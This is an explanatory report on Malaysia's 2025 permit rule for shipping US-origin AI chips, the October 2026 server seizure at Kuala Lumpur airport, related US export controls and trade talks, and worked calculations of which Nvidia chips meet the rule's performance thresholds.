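# Malaysia's permit rule for AI chip shipments and the October 2026 seizure at Kuala Lumpur airport

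## What is the permit rule, and why do AI chips pass through Malaysia?

Malaysia's permit rule, an export control that took effect on 14 July 2025, requires a permit for every shipment of high-performance US-origin AI chips out of or through the country. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced it that day in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). On 15 October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport stopped 30 servers that were due to leave for another Asian country without a permit, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The cargo was worth about RM49.5 million, or US$12 million. The higher figure in the headline of AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026)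 is in Singapore dollars.

The rule stems from concern about AI chips reaching China. The US government restricts which AI chips may go there, but restricted chips may still get there through a third country. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, links the rule to concern that traders were misusing Malaysia as a stopover to get round the US restrictions.

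### Chips, servers and training

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. An AI model works by multiplying big tables of numbers many times over. That work splits easily into pieces that can run side by side, but an ordinary processor runs only a few of them at once. Most AI chips descend from graphics processors, which is why people in the trade still call them GPUs. The American company Nvidia sells most AI chips, and its best-known rival is AMD, also American.

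Buyers seldom handle a single chip. A manufacturer typically mounts eight on one board with fast links between them, adds ordinary processors, memory, network cards and a lot of cooling, and sells the assembled machine as an AI server, which can weigh well over 100 kilograms. The Malaysian rule covers servers as well as loose chips, and would have little effect if it left servers out. It uses its own definition of an "advanced AI chip", which is a chip that meets the performance thresholds in an annex to the Directive, the legal text behind MITI's announcement.

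Developers want thousands of AI chips mainly because training a large model on one chip would take too long. In training, a developer adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model by running text and other data through it. Meta reported using about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest of its Llama 3 models in 2024. A chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice would need 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years, for a run of that size. Sixteen thousand such chips working together would finish in about ten weeks. They would fill 2,000 servers of eight chips each, which would have to be in one place or very well connected. Thirty servers are far too few for such a run, but they are enough to train smaller models or to run a finished one for paying customers, and a buyer can accumulate more.

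### One shipment, from factory to user

Export control has its own words for the stages of a journey, and an invented shipment shows what each one means.

Suppose a factory in California assembles ten AI servers and sells them to a cloud company in Jakarta. Shipping the servers from the United States to Indonesia is an export. A year later, the Jakarta company sells them to a buyer in Mumbai. Shipping them to India is a re-export, which means sending goods on from the country they first went to. US law still applies to the re-export because US controls on these chips stay with the hardware when it changes owners.

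The freight company routes the crates through Kuala Lumpur. They are in transit if they stay on the same aircraft while it refuels, and transhipped if handlers move them to a second aircraft. Between flights, the crates sit in a free zone, where companies can hold and forward goods without formally importing them for customs duty. Nobody in Malaysia has bought or used the servers, but Malaysian officers can open the crates while they are on Malaysian soil.

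Now suppose the buyer in Mumbai exists only on paper, and the second aircraft flies to Hong Kong. This is diversion, which means delivering goods to a user or country other than the one declared in the paperwork or approved by the authorities. A transhipment point is convenient for diversion because the cargo changes planes there, and its paperwork often changes too.

If a data centre near Kuala Lumpur instead bought the ten servers, used them for a year and then sold them abroad, the sale would be an export under Malaysian law and a re-export under US law. The seller would need to deal with both governments, since a Malaysian permit and a US licence do not replace each other.

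### Which chips could go to China in October 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has changed them repeatedly since. In October 2026, exporting any chip in the controlled class to China still required a licence, but the chance of getting one had changed.

BIS set the current line in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The line depends on a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and its memory bandwidth. TPP is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory. Officials decide applications to sell to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per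 second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. For anything stronger, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, they start from a presumption of denial and in practice refuse.

Even chips in the weaker group can be sold to China only under certain conditions. The seller must certify that the sale will not delay deliveries to American customers, and total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they are shipped, and the Chinese recipient must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

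This applies only to exports from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for re-exports to China from third countries, covering the H200 as well as stronger chips. So in October 2026 a company could send an H200 from California to Shenzhen with a licence, but had almost no chance of getting a licence to send the same chip there from Kuala Lumpur.

The presumption of denial also covers sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that a buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China needs a licence wherever the buyer is located. The article describes an 18-month gap in which such firms may have bought Blackwell chips without a licence, but Trump administration officials disputed that there had been any gap.

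The US Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to a congressional committee cited in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Approval did not guarantee delivery, because China's own government held back imports to reduce the country's dependence on US technology. By early November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its consent, Reuters reported in an article carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, before it stopped selling them there.

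Smuggling in October 2026 is a little puzzling because the US government was licensing chips by the hundred thousand, but the rules suggest some possible reasons. The licenses did not cover Blackwell chips. Ya Libnan reports that only ten Chinese companies have US approval to buy the H200. A buyer who cannot get the Chinese government's consent also has a motive to avoid official channels in China. None of this proves where the seized servers were going, and Malaysian customs has not named the destination.

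Until 19 November 2026, an American seller could generally ship advanced chips to a Malaysian buyer without a licence, provided that the buyer was not Chinese-owned and the seller had no reason to expect a forbidden use. BIS then imposed a licence requirement, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before that, anyone planning to divert chips to China needed to send them first to a country like Malaysia, which could receive chips that could not be shipped to China directly.

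### Why Malaysia

Several countries fitted that description, and in November BIS named Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil alongside Malaysia. Malaysia stands out because so many AI chips are there for legitimate reasons.

Its data centre boom began next door. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they were straining its land, water and electricity, and about $35 billion of investment went across the border to the Malaysian state of Johor, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft came, and so did Tencent and Alibaba. The property consultancy JLL expects Johor's capacity to grow eightfold to 7,000 megawatts if companies build everything now planned, which implies somewhat under 900 megawatts at present. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity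 they can draw. The figure says nothing directly about how many AI chips are inside.)

Data centres made up RM95.8 billion of Malaysia's approved investment in the first half of 2026, or 43.9 per cent of the total, up from RM1.25 billion and 0.4 per cent in all of 2021, according to Shannon Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) in The Straits Times. The national statistics department credited the data centre boom with helping to lift construction, electronics manufacturing and digital services in the third quarter of 2026, when the economy grew by 5.5 per cent, according to AsiaOne's *Data centre boom powers Malaysia's Q3 GDP to 5.5% expansion, DOSM says* (2026).

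Official totals for approved data centre projects differ. MITI told Parliament that the authorities had approved 60 projects worth RM368.39 billion, roughly $90 billion, in Peninsular Malaysia between the creation of a government task force on data centres in 2025 and 1 November 2026. Only four of these were operating, while 13 were under construction and 43 were still planned, as Awani's *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion* reports. In mid-October, the Digital Ministry had counted 27 projects worth RM225.97 billion under the same task force, according to The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026). Officials are very unlikely to have approved another 33 projects in two and a half weeks, so the two ministries are probably counting different things.

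Electricity may limit how many of the planned data centres are built. Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026) reports that the research firm BMI expects Johor's data centres to take 18 per cent of the peninsula's power supply by 2031, up from 6 per cent in 2026, and thinks grid connections could hold them back more than a shortage of power stations.

Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, the figure that draws the most attention abroad. Outsiders have little to check this estimate against because Malaysian regulations do not require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia requires the cloud companies it works with to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services, so the estimate for the whole sector is close to Nvidia's limit for its partners.

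Most of that Chinese business does not break the permit rule, which applies when hardware leaves Malaysia. A company in Shenzhen that rents computing time in Johor sends in its data and gets back results, while the chips stay where they are. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, so a dealer who orders several hundred servers for a Malaysian address looks much like any other supplier to the boom. Officials may not ask about the servers until somebody tries to move them out of the country.

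Other shipments have nothing to do with the data centres. The servers seized in October were on their way from one Asian country to another and only changed hands or planes in Malaysia. For shipments like these, the country's older electronics trade matters more. Foreign companies have assembled and tested chips in Malaysia since the early 1970s, and officials often put its share of the world's chip packaging and testing at about 13 per cent. Most of that work is on ordinary chips for cars, phones and appliances, but it means that electronics pass through the main airport all the time. The October cargo was falsely described as "electric components", an unremarkable label there.

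Air freight also suits the servers because flying one costs little compared with its price. The seized servers were worth about RM1.65 million (about $400,000) each. The airport also has a free zone where cargo can wait for its next flight. In the Fortune report, the customs department says the syndicate used Malaysia as a transit point to avoid restrictions on the way to the servers' next destination.

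### Who does what in Malaysia

MITI is the ministry in charge of the rule, which draws its legal power from the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, Malaysia's export control law. The Strategic Trade Controller, an official under the ministry, issued the Directive, according to *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim. MITI also courts investment from the companies that buy the chips, which can conflict with its job of deciding on chip permits. Its 2025 announcement describes the ministry as the "primary driver" in making Malaysia a preferred destination for investment.

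Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller*, a company emails a form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the chips are to leave or pass through Malaysia. The Secretariat evaluates the form and tells the company by email whether it needs a permit.

The Royal Malaysian Customs Department inspects cargo at ports and airports, including the free zones, and made the October seizure. It also holds import and export records, which MITI needs for questions it cannot answer from permit forms alone. In November 2026, after allegations that a Singapore-based cloud company had diverted Nvidia chips to China, MITI said it was checking with Customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had since left and, if so, whether they had left lawfully.

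## Why did Malaysia adopt the rule in July 2025?

When MITI announced the permit rule on 14 July 2025, Malaysia was negotiating tariffs with the United States. US officials had been asking Malaysia since at least March to track Nvidia chips. Ten days before the announcement, Bloomberg had reported that the US Commerce Department was drafting its own limits on chip shipments to Malaysia. MITI mentioned none of this in its statement and presented the rule as a way to stop traders misusing Malaysian territory.

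### The American cap that never took effect

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers of access to American AI chips. Close allies could buy almost freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically nothing. Malaysia was in the middle tier with most of the world. Each country in that tier could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, although companies that met American security standards could apply for more. A data centre needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, so the basic allowance would have supported about 70 megawatts of data centres, while the state of Johor alone was planning for thousands of megawatts.

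The Trump administration dropped the cap on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, but left the formal repeal for later.

That was good news for Malaysia, but nobody knew what would replace the cap. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data centre operator", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025). He also wanted an approved American company to run the cloud service. Applied literally, these conditions would have shut out every Malaysian, Singaporean and Chinese operator in Johor.

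### The Singapore fraud case

Malaysia had meanwhile come up in a criminal case in Singapore. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers there raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three men the next day with defrauding server suppliers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025).

At a press conference on 3 March, K Shanmugam, then Singapore's home affairs and law minister, said that the American server makers Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He did not know whether they had stayed there. He said only that Singapore's investigators thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). When reporters asked about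 DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had startled the AI industry in January, he declined to speculate. He also said that the case had started with an anonymous tip-off and that the US had made no request.

The charges were for fraud because the men had allegedly lied to the sellers. Chua (2025), in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*, reported that two of them stood accused of assuring Supermicro that the servers would go to nobody except the authorised recipients. On 13 March, prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). That is about thirty times the value of the cargo seized at Kuala Lumpur in October 2026. (By July 2026, Singapore had brought charges against four people and four companies, according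 to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026).)

The case was awkward for Malaysia. Shanmugam had asked both the US and Malaysia for help, and he pointed out that Malaysia would have any information about where the servers went next. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* reports that Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then the minister in charge of MITI, said Malaysian investigators had found no evidence that the servers ever reached the data centre that had supposedly bought them. If somebody had flown them out again, there would probably have been no permit application to check, because Malaysia did not then treat AI servers as controlled goods.

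### What US officials asked for

Zafrul told the Financial Times in an interview published on 24 March 2025 that the US wanted Malaysia to "monitor every shipment that comes to Malaysia when it involves Nvidia chips", according to The Star's *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements* (2025). He said the US wanted servers to end up in the data centres they were meant for and "not suddenly move to another ship". Fortune (2025) reported that he had formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten the regulations. Malaysia had therefore publicly promised to act on the US requests almost four months before the permit rule.

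Tariffs soon gave the US another means of pressure. On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced a 24 per cent tariff on Malaysian goods, then suspended it to allow time for negotiation. Talks began in May and lasted six months, according to The Vibes' *ART* (2025). From 6 May, only MITI could issue non-preferential certificates of origin for exports to the US, a change meant to make it harder for traders to pass off other countries' goods as Malaysian. This early measure resembled the later chip rule.

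In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March with hard drives full of data, according to the AFP account in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). They reportedly planned to train AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the finished models home, which would get round the chip controls without smuggling chips.

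MITI responded on 18 June that it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It added that servers with Nvidia and other AI chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions". But it offered to help any government that wanted assistance monitoring goods under its own export controls. China's foreign ministry objected to anyone "coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China".

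Less than four weeks later, MITI required a permit to ship such servers out. But the rule would not have stopped the engineers, because the chips never left Malaysia. The June report probably mattered because it added to Malaysia's reputation in Washington as a weak point.

### Ten days in July

On 4 July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand, to stop China getting them through intermediaries there. The draft could still change, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025). Malay Mail (2025) reported that the administration planned to issue the rule together with the formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule. Asked earlier about such curbs, MITI had told Bloomberg that the technology sector needed clear and consistent policies.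 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said before the report that there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion, though he did not name a country.

Three days after the Bloomberg report, Trump wrote to Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim that the tariff on Malaysian goods would be 25 per cent from 1 August. Malaysia adopted the permit rule a week later.

MITI described the rule as a way to "close regulatory gaps" while it reviewed whether to add high-performance US chips to the Strategic Items List, Malaysia's list of goods that always need a permit. It set no deadline for the review. The rule took effect immediately under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, a catch-all control that can cover unlisted goods if they may be used for a restricted activity.

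MITI did not say what the gaps were, but the most obvious one is clear from its June statement. The chips were not on the list, so an exporter who claimed to know of no forbidden use could ship them out without telling anyone. Adding them to the list would have been tidier, but Section 12 was already in force and MITI could use it at once. That speed would have appealed to the ministry, which had just read about an American draft.

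In the last paragraph of its statement, MITI told companies to comply with the international obligations that applied to them "to avoid any secondary sanctions on their businesses". Secondary sanctions are penalties that one country imposes on foreign companies for dealing with people or firms it has sanctioned. In practice, the risk to an AI company comes from the US. Malaysia has long held that it recognises only United Nations sanctions, not those of individual countries, so MITI would have found it hard to say that it was enforcing American law. It could instead control American chips under a Malaysian law and warn companies that ignoring US restrictions might lead to penalties.

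Although the statement never mentions China, news organisations linked the rule to it. Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) described the rule as a sign that Malaysia wanted to clamp down on diversion to places like China.

### What Malaysia stood to lose

Malaysia exported goods worth RM198.65 billion to the US in 2024, more than to any other country, according to MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). The ministry published this defence of the trade agreement after signing it, and warned that without a deal the tariff would be at least 24 per cent instead of 19. Semiconductors made up RM56.2 billion of the exports, and the US was considering separate tariffs on them under another law. On the other RM142 billion or so, the higher rate would add at most RM7 billion a year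 in duty. American importers would pay it initially, but Malaysian factories would lose orders.

Access to US chips also mattered because an AI data centre is of little use without chips, and there was no comparable supplier outside the US. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the data centre investment Malaysia has attracted since 2021 at nearly US$100 billion. Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing brought in RM123.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

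Events in November 2026 suggest how a US curb could have affected Malaysia's data centre sector in 2025. Teoh reports that, with new US controls in prospect, banking executives said about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled. The sector was smaller in July 2025, so the potential losses were smaller, but a larger share of it was still only planned, and lenders can withdraw from projects that haven't been built.

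By comparison, the permit rule cost Malaysia little, because the country earns little from servers that only pass through its airport, and a data centre that keeps its chips in the country never needs a permit.

### What the trade agreement says about export controls

The tariff fell to 19 per cent at the end of July 2025. In August, a Bernama report on the terms the two sides had reached placed the controls on AI chips under "Section 5 - Economic and National Security" of the negotiations. It gave 14 July as the date from which Malaysia would enforce stricter measures, according to The Sun's *Malaysia clarifies rare earth export terms with US under trade deal*. The rule was therefore part of the tariff deal by August, whether or not MITI had intended that in July.

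Trump and Anwar signed the final agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) goes much further than the permit rule. It requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls" that the US has in force, and to stop Malaysian companies from undermining those controls or backfilling, which means supplying what American companies may not. Malaysia must also cooperate in restricting its citizens' dealings with companies on US blacklists, including BIS's Entity List. These duties are subject to Malaysia's own laws and procedures.

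In return, the US promised very little on chips. If it decides that Malaysia is cooperating on security, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its export controls, but it does not have to. A separate clause on transshipment covers the evasion of US customs duties, not chips bound for China.

The agreement was unpopular in Malaysia, where critics said it gave away national sovereignty. Zafrul told Parliament that the agreement was "the geopolitical reality we face as a freely trading nation", according to a news report reposted by BRICS Info. MITI's question-and-answer document described Article 5.2 in milder terms, as an undertaking to cooperate in controlling sensitive goods, subject to Malaysian law, and cited the Strategic Trade Act as Malaysia's existing framework. It left out the commitment to align with all US unilateral controls, the part critics had most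 reason to worry about.

The agreement has never bound Malaysia. It takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. Malaysia had not ratified it by 20 February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the deal was meant to reduce. The ruling removed the agreement's legal basis on the American side. Free Malaysia Today's *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified* (2026) reported that Johari Abdul Ghani, who had succeeded Zafrul as minister, declared the agreement null and void in mid-March.

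He seems to have backed away from this the next day, when he said that Malaysia had heard nothing from the US about a cancellation. The economist Tham Siew Yean reports this in Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* and argues that the court's decision may have left the security provisions intact, since they never depended on the emergency tariffs. Either side can end the agreement with 180 days' written notice, but neither had given formal notice by 19 March, according to RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026). In July, Johari said that the government would consult members of Parliament before deciding whether to ratify the agreement, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

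By November, the Malaysian government was relying on the deal it had called void. In July, the US had imposed a 10 per cent tariff over forced labour, and it now proposed up to 18 per cent more over excess production capacity. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reported Johari's reply that the agreement capped the total at 19 per cent. On 1 December, he told Parliament that the combined rate could reach 28 per cent and that Malaysia wanted the US to take its commitments under the agreement into account, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026). His case looks weak because another article of the agreement lets either country impose extra tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices. The US expects to settle the rate in the first quarter of 2027.

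### A concession or self-protection?

There is a good case that the rule was a concession to the US. Zafrul said in March 2025 that Washington was asking for tighter control, but MITI was still describing AI servers as uncontrolled goods in mid-June. The change came within ten days of the Bloomberg report and within a week of the tariff letter. The rule also applies only to US-origin chips. If Malaysia had been worried about powerful AI chips in general, it would have had no reason to exclude equally powerful chips from Chinese companies like Huawei. The August report describes the rule as one of the terms of the tariff talks.

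The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Malaysia had announced in March that it would tighten its regulations. The American draft may only have sped up a change it had already planned. Malaysia's 19 per cent tariff rate doesn't look like a reward for the chip rule in particular either, since Thailand, Indonesia, the Philippines and Cambodia got the same rate.

The other explanation is that Malaysia was protecting its supply of chips and its reputation among companies that trade through it. This fits what MITI wrote about secondary sanctions and the misuse of Malaysian jurisdiction, although a ministry would write much the same if it had given in to US pressure. The design of the rule is better evidence. According to Zafrul, the US had asked Malaysia to monitor every Nvidia shipment entering the country. The permit rule instead covers shipments that leave or pass through Malaysia.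 It addressed the kind of diversion that embarrassed Malaysia in the Singapore case without restricting who may use the chips inside the country, including the Chinese customers who use much of its data centre capacity.

The rule also outlasted the deal. It rests on a Malaysian statute and does not depend on a trade agreement, and customs officers seized the servers at Kuala Lumpur airport seven months after Johari called the agreement void. This shows that the rule was more than a way to bargain in the tariff talks. Malaysia may still have kept it because of American pressure, since the US could still cut off the supply of chips.

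The most likely explanation combines the two accounts. Malaysia probably would not have controlled these chips in 2025 without US pressure, since nothing suggests it had planned to before the US asked. Once it had to act, it chose a measure that addressed the most damaging complaint and placed almost no burden on its own data centres.

It is hard to say whether the permit rule helped Malaysia. The curb that Bloomberg described did not take effect in 2025, and most Malaysian buyers could still import chips without a US licence until November 2026. But the same was true of Thailand, the other country named in the draft, so it is difficult to attribute the delay to Malaysia's rule.

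Anwar took a similar position when the American licence requirement came. He accepted it for American companies in Malaysia but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This position is difficult to put into practice because investors from elsewhere who want Nvidia chips still have to buy them from an American company.

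## Which chips and servers does the rule cover?

The rule covers chips above certain performance thresholds and any computer that contains one. This includes most of the AI chips that data centres buy and a few of the strongest gaming cards. Annex I of MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) sets thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, rather than naming products. A shipper can calculate both quantities from published specifications. The thresholds apply to any kind of chip, and the annex's examples include graphics processors, chips built for a single purpose and chips that the customer can reprogram.

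### Total processing performance

The annex defines TPP by a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

"Mac" stands for multiply-accumulate, the step that AI chips repeat over and over, in which they multiply two numbers and add the result to a third (D = A × B + C). MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of these steps, in trillions, that the chip could perform per second. The formula doubles this number because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The figures on manufacturers' data sheets (in TOPS or teraflops, both meaning trillions of operations per second) already include this doubling, so a shipper can multiply the advertised figure by the bit length.

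The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. If the two numbers differ in length, the longer one counts. A chip can usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels out this advantage. A TPP of 4800 corresponds to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's TPP still varies with the bit length, the highest value counts. The TPP of a chip with several processing units is the sum of the TPPs of those units.

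Annex I uses only the "dense" figure, which is the speed of a chip that performs every multiplication. Many data sheets also give a higher "sparse" figure. AI models often contain many zeros, and recent Nvidia chips can skip some of the multiplications by zero. This feature, called sparsity, doubles the speed of standard operations, according to Nvidia's technical description of the H100. Nvidia's H100 data sheet marks the sparse figures with an asterisk, and anyone who overlooks it will get a TPP twice as high as the correct one.

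### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only dies that do the computing, not memory, and only if their transistors are non-planar, meaning they stand up from the surface instead of lying flat. Nearly all advanced processors have had such transistors since the mid-2010s, so for a modern AI chip the applicable area is usually that of the whole processor.

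Without this second measure, a manufacturer could get round a TPP limit by selling smaller chips and letting customers buy more of them. Half of an Nvidia A100 would have a TPP of about 2,500, well below 4,800, but its density would be the same as the whole chip's.

### The four thresholds

Category 3U090, the main entry in Annex I, covers a chip that meets any one of these four conditions:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
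|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2400 or more, but less than 4800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

The Directive imposes the same duties for chips in both halves of the table, so the criteria can be simplified. A chip is covered if it has a TPP of at least 4800, a TPP of at least 2400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1600 and a density of at least 3.2.

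The one exception covers chips with a TPP below 4800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres, however high their density. This mainly benefits gaming cards, which have high performance for their die size.

### Five chips worked through

The table applies the formulas to five Nvidia products, using dense figures throughout.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second × bit length | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Covered by 3U090? |
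|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version) | 989.4 × 16 | 15,830 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes |
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 1,676 × 4 | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 | Yes |
| GeForce RTX 5080 | 900.5 × 4 | 3,602 | 378 | 9.5 | No, because of the exception |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the highest threshold. Its data sheet lists 1,979 teraflops at 16 bits with sparsity, and the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood gives the dense figure as 989.4. He describes the H200 as the same processor with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP. Nvidia's newer B200, from the Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000. Annex I covers both the H200 and the B200, although the US treats them very differently when a Chinese company wants to buy them.

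The A100, released in 2020, exceeds the TPP threshold by only 4 per cent. Nvidia's *A100 Datasheet* lists dense rates of 312 at 16 bits, 624 at 8 bits and 1,248 at 4 bits, each of which gives a TPP of 4,992. The chip would be covered even if the threshold were slightly higher, because its die size, which Nvidia gives as 826 square millimetres, puts its density above 5.92.

The H20 narrowly misses every threshold. Nvidia designed it for Chinese customers after the US adopted these same thresholds in 2023. Its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400, and its density is too low for the conditions that start at 1,600. The density is low because the die is as large as the H100's but much of it is switched off. A chip with the same performance and a die of 740 square millimetres or less would be covered. A shipper who mistakenly used the sparse performance figure would calculate the H20's TPP as 4,736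 and wrongly conclude that it was covered.

Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090, released in 2025, at 3,352 "AI TOPS". That is a sparse figure for 4-bit numbers, so the calculation halves it and multiplies by 4, giving a TPP of 6,704. This is too high for the exception, so the rule covers the card even though it is sold for gaming. The RTX 5080's performance density is high enough for it to be covered, but the exception applies because its TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia also made a version of the RTX 5090 for China, the RTX 5090 D, which has 2,375 AI TOPS and a TPP of 4,750.

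### Servers and circuit boards

Category 4U090, the entry for servers, probably matters more at the airport. It covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one chip over the 3U090 thresholds. A server with a single H100 is covered, and so is a board of eight H100s removed from its server. There is no minimum quantity or value. A gaming computer with an RTX 5090 is also listed, but whether its owner needs a permit also depends on what the law requires beyond Annex I.

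The thresholds apply to each chip separately. Eight H20s in one server have a combined TPP of 18,944, more than an H100, but the server is not covered because none of its chips is. (The American rule of November 2026 does add up TPP, across whole data centres.)

MITI's exception for chips not meant for data centres appears only under 3U090, while 4U090 covers any assembly with a chip that "meets or exceeds the limit in 3U090.a". The RTX 5080, one of the weaker gaming cards, exceeds that limit, with a TPP above 1600 and a density above 5.92. Read literally, the annex exempts the card's chip when it is shipped on its own but controls the card and every computer that contains it.

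The US text avoids this result with a note extending the exception to computers and other products, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shows. MITI left that note out. The ministry seems unlikely to have meant to control ordinary gaming computers, and its officials would probably apply the exception to them too, but a cautious freight company might still want to ask the ministry.

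### What the ".u" categories add

The annex has seven more categories: 3A001.u, 4A003.u, 4A004.u, 4A005.u, 5A002.u, 5A004.u and 5U992. They cover products that meet the AI thresholds but also fall under another classification. For example, AI servers usually encrypt data, and encryption equipment has its own categories. Without the extra entries, a shipper might argue that a server was encryption equipment and therefore not an AI product.

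This idea comes from the US rules too. Until October 2023, they used a general phrase to cover any other controlled product that met the AI thresholds. BIS then replaced that phrase with new ".z" paragraphs in nine named categories, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Malaysia copied the seven hardware categories and left out the two for software.

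Six of the seven Annex I entries may be legally redundant in Malaysia. They describe goods on the Strategic Items List, and Baker McKenzie points out that those goods need a permit whether or not Annex I covers them. The exception is 5U992, which is for mass-market encryption products that the list normally doesn't cover. The other six entries are still useful for paperwork because they give a server with an American ".z" code an obvious Malaysian equivalent.

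### What Malaysia copied and what it left out

Category 3U090 has the same thresholds, formulas and exception as 3A090 in the US control list. MITI even copied an error from the US text, which refers to the performance that a manufacturer claims in an "annual or brochure", where "annual" should evidently be "a manual".

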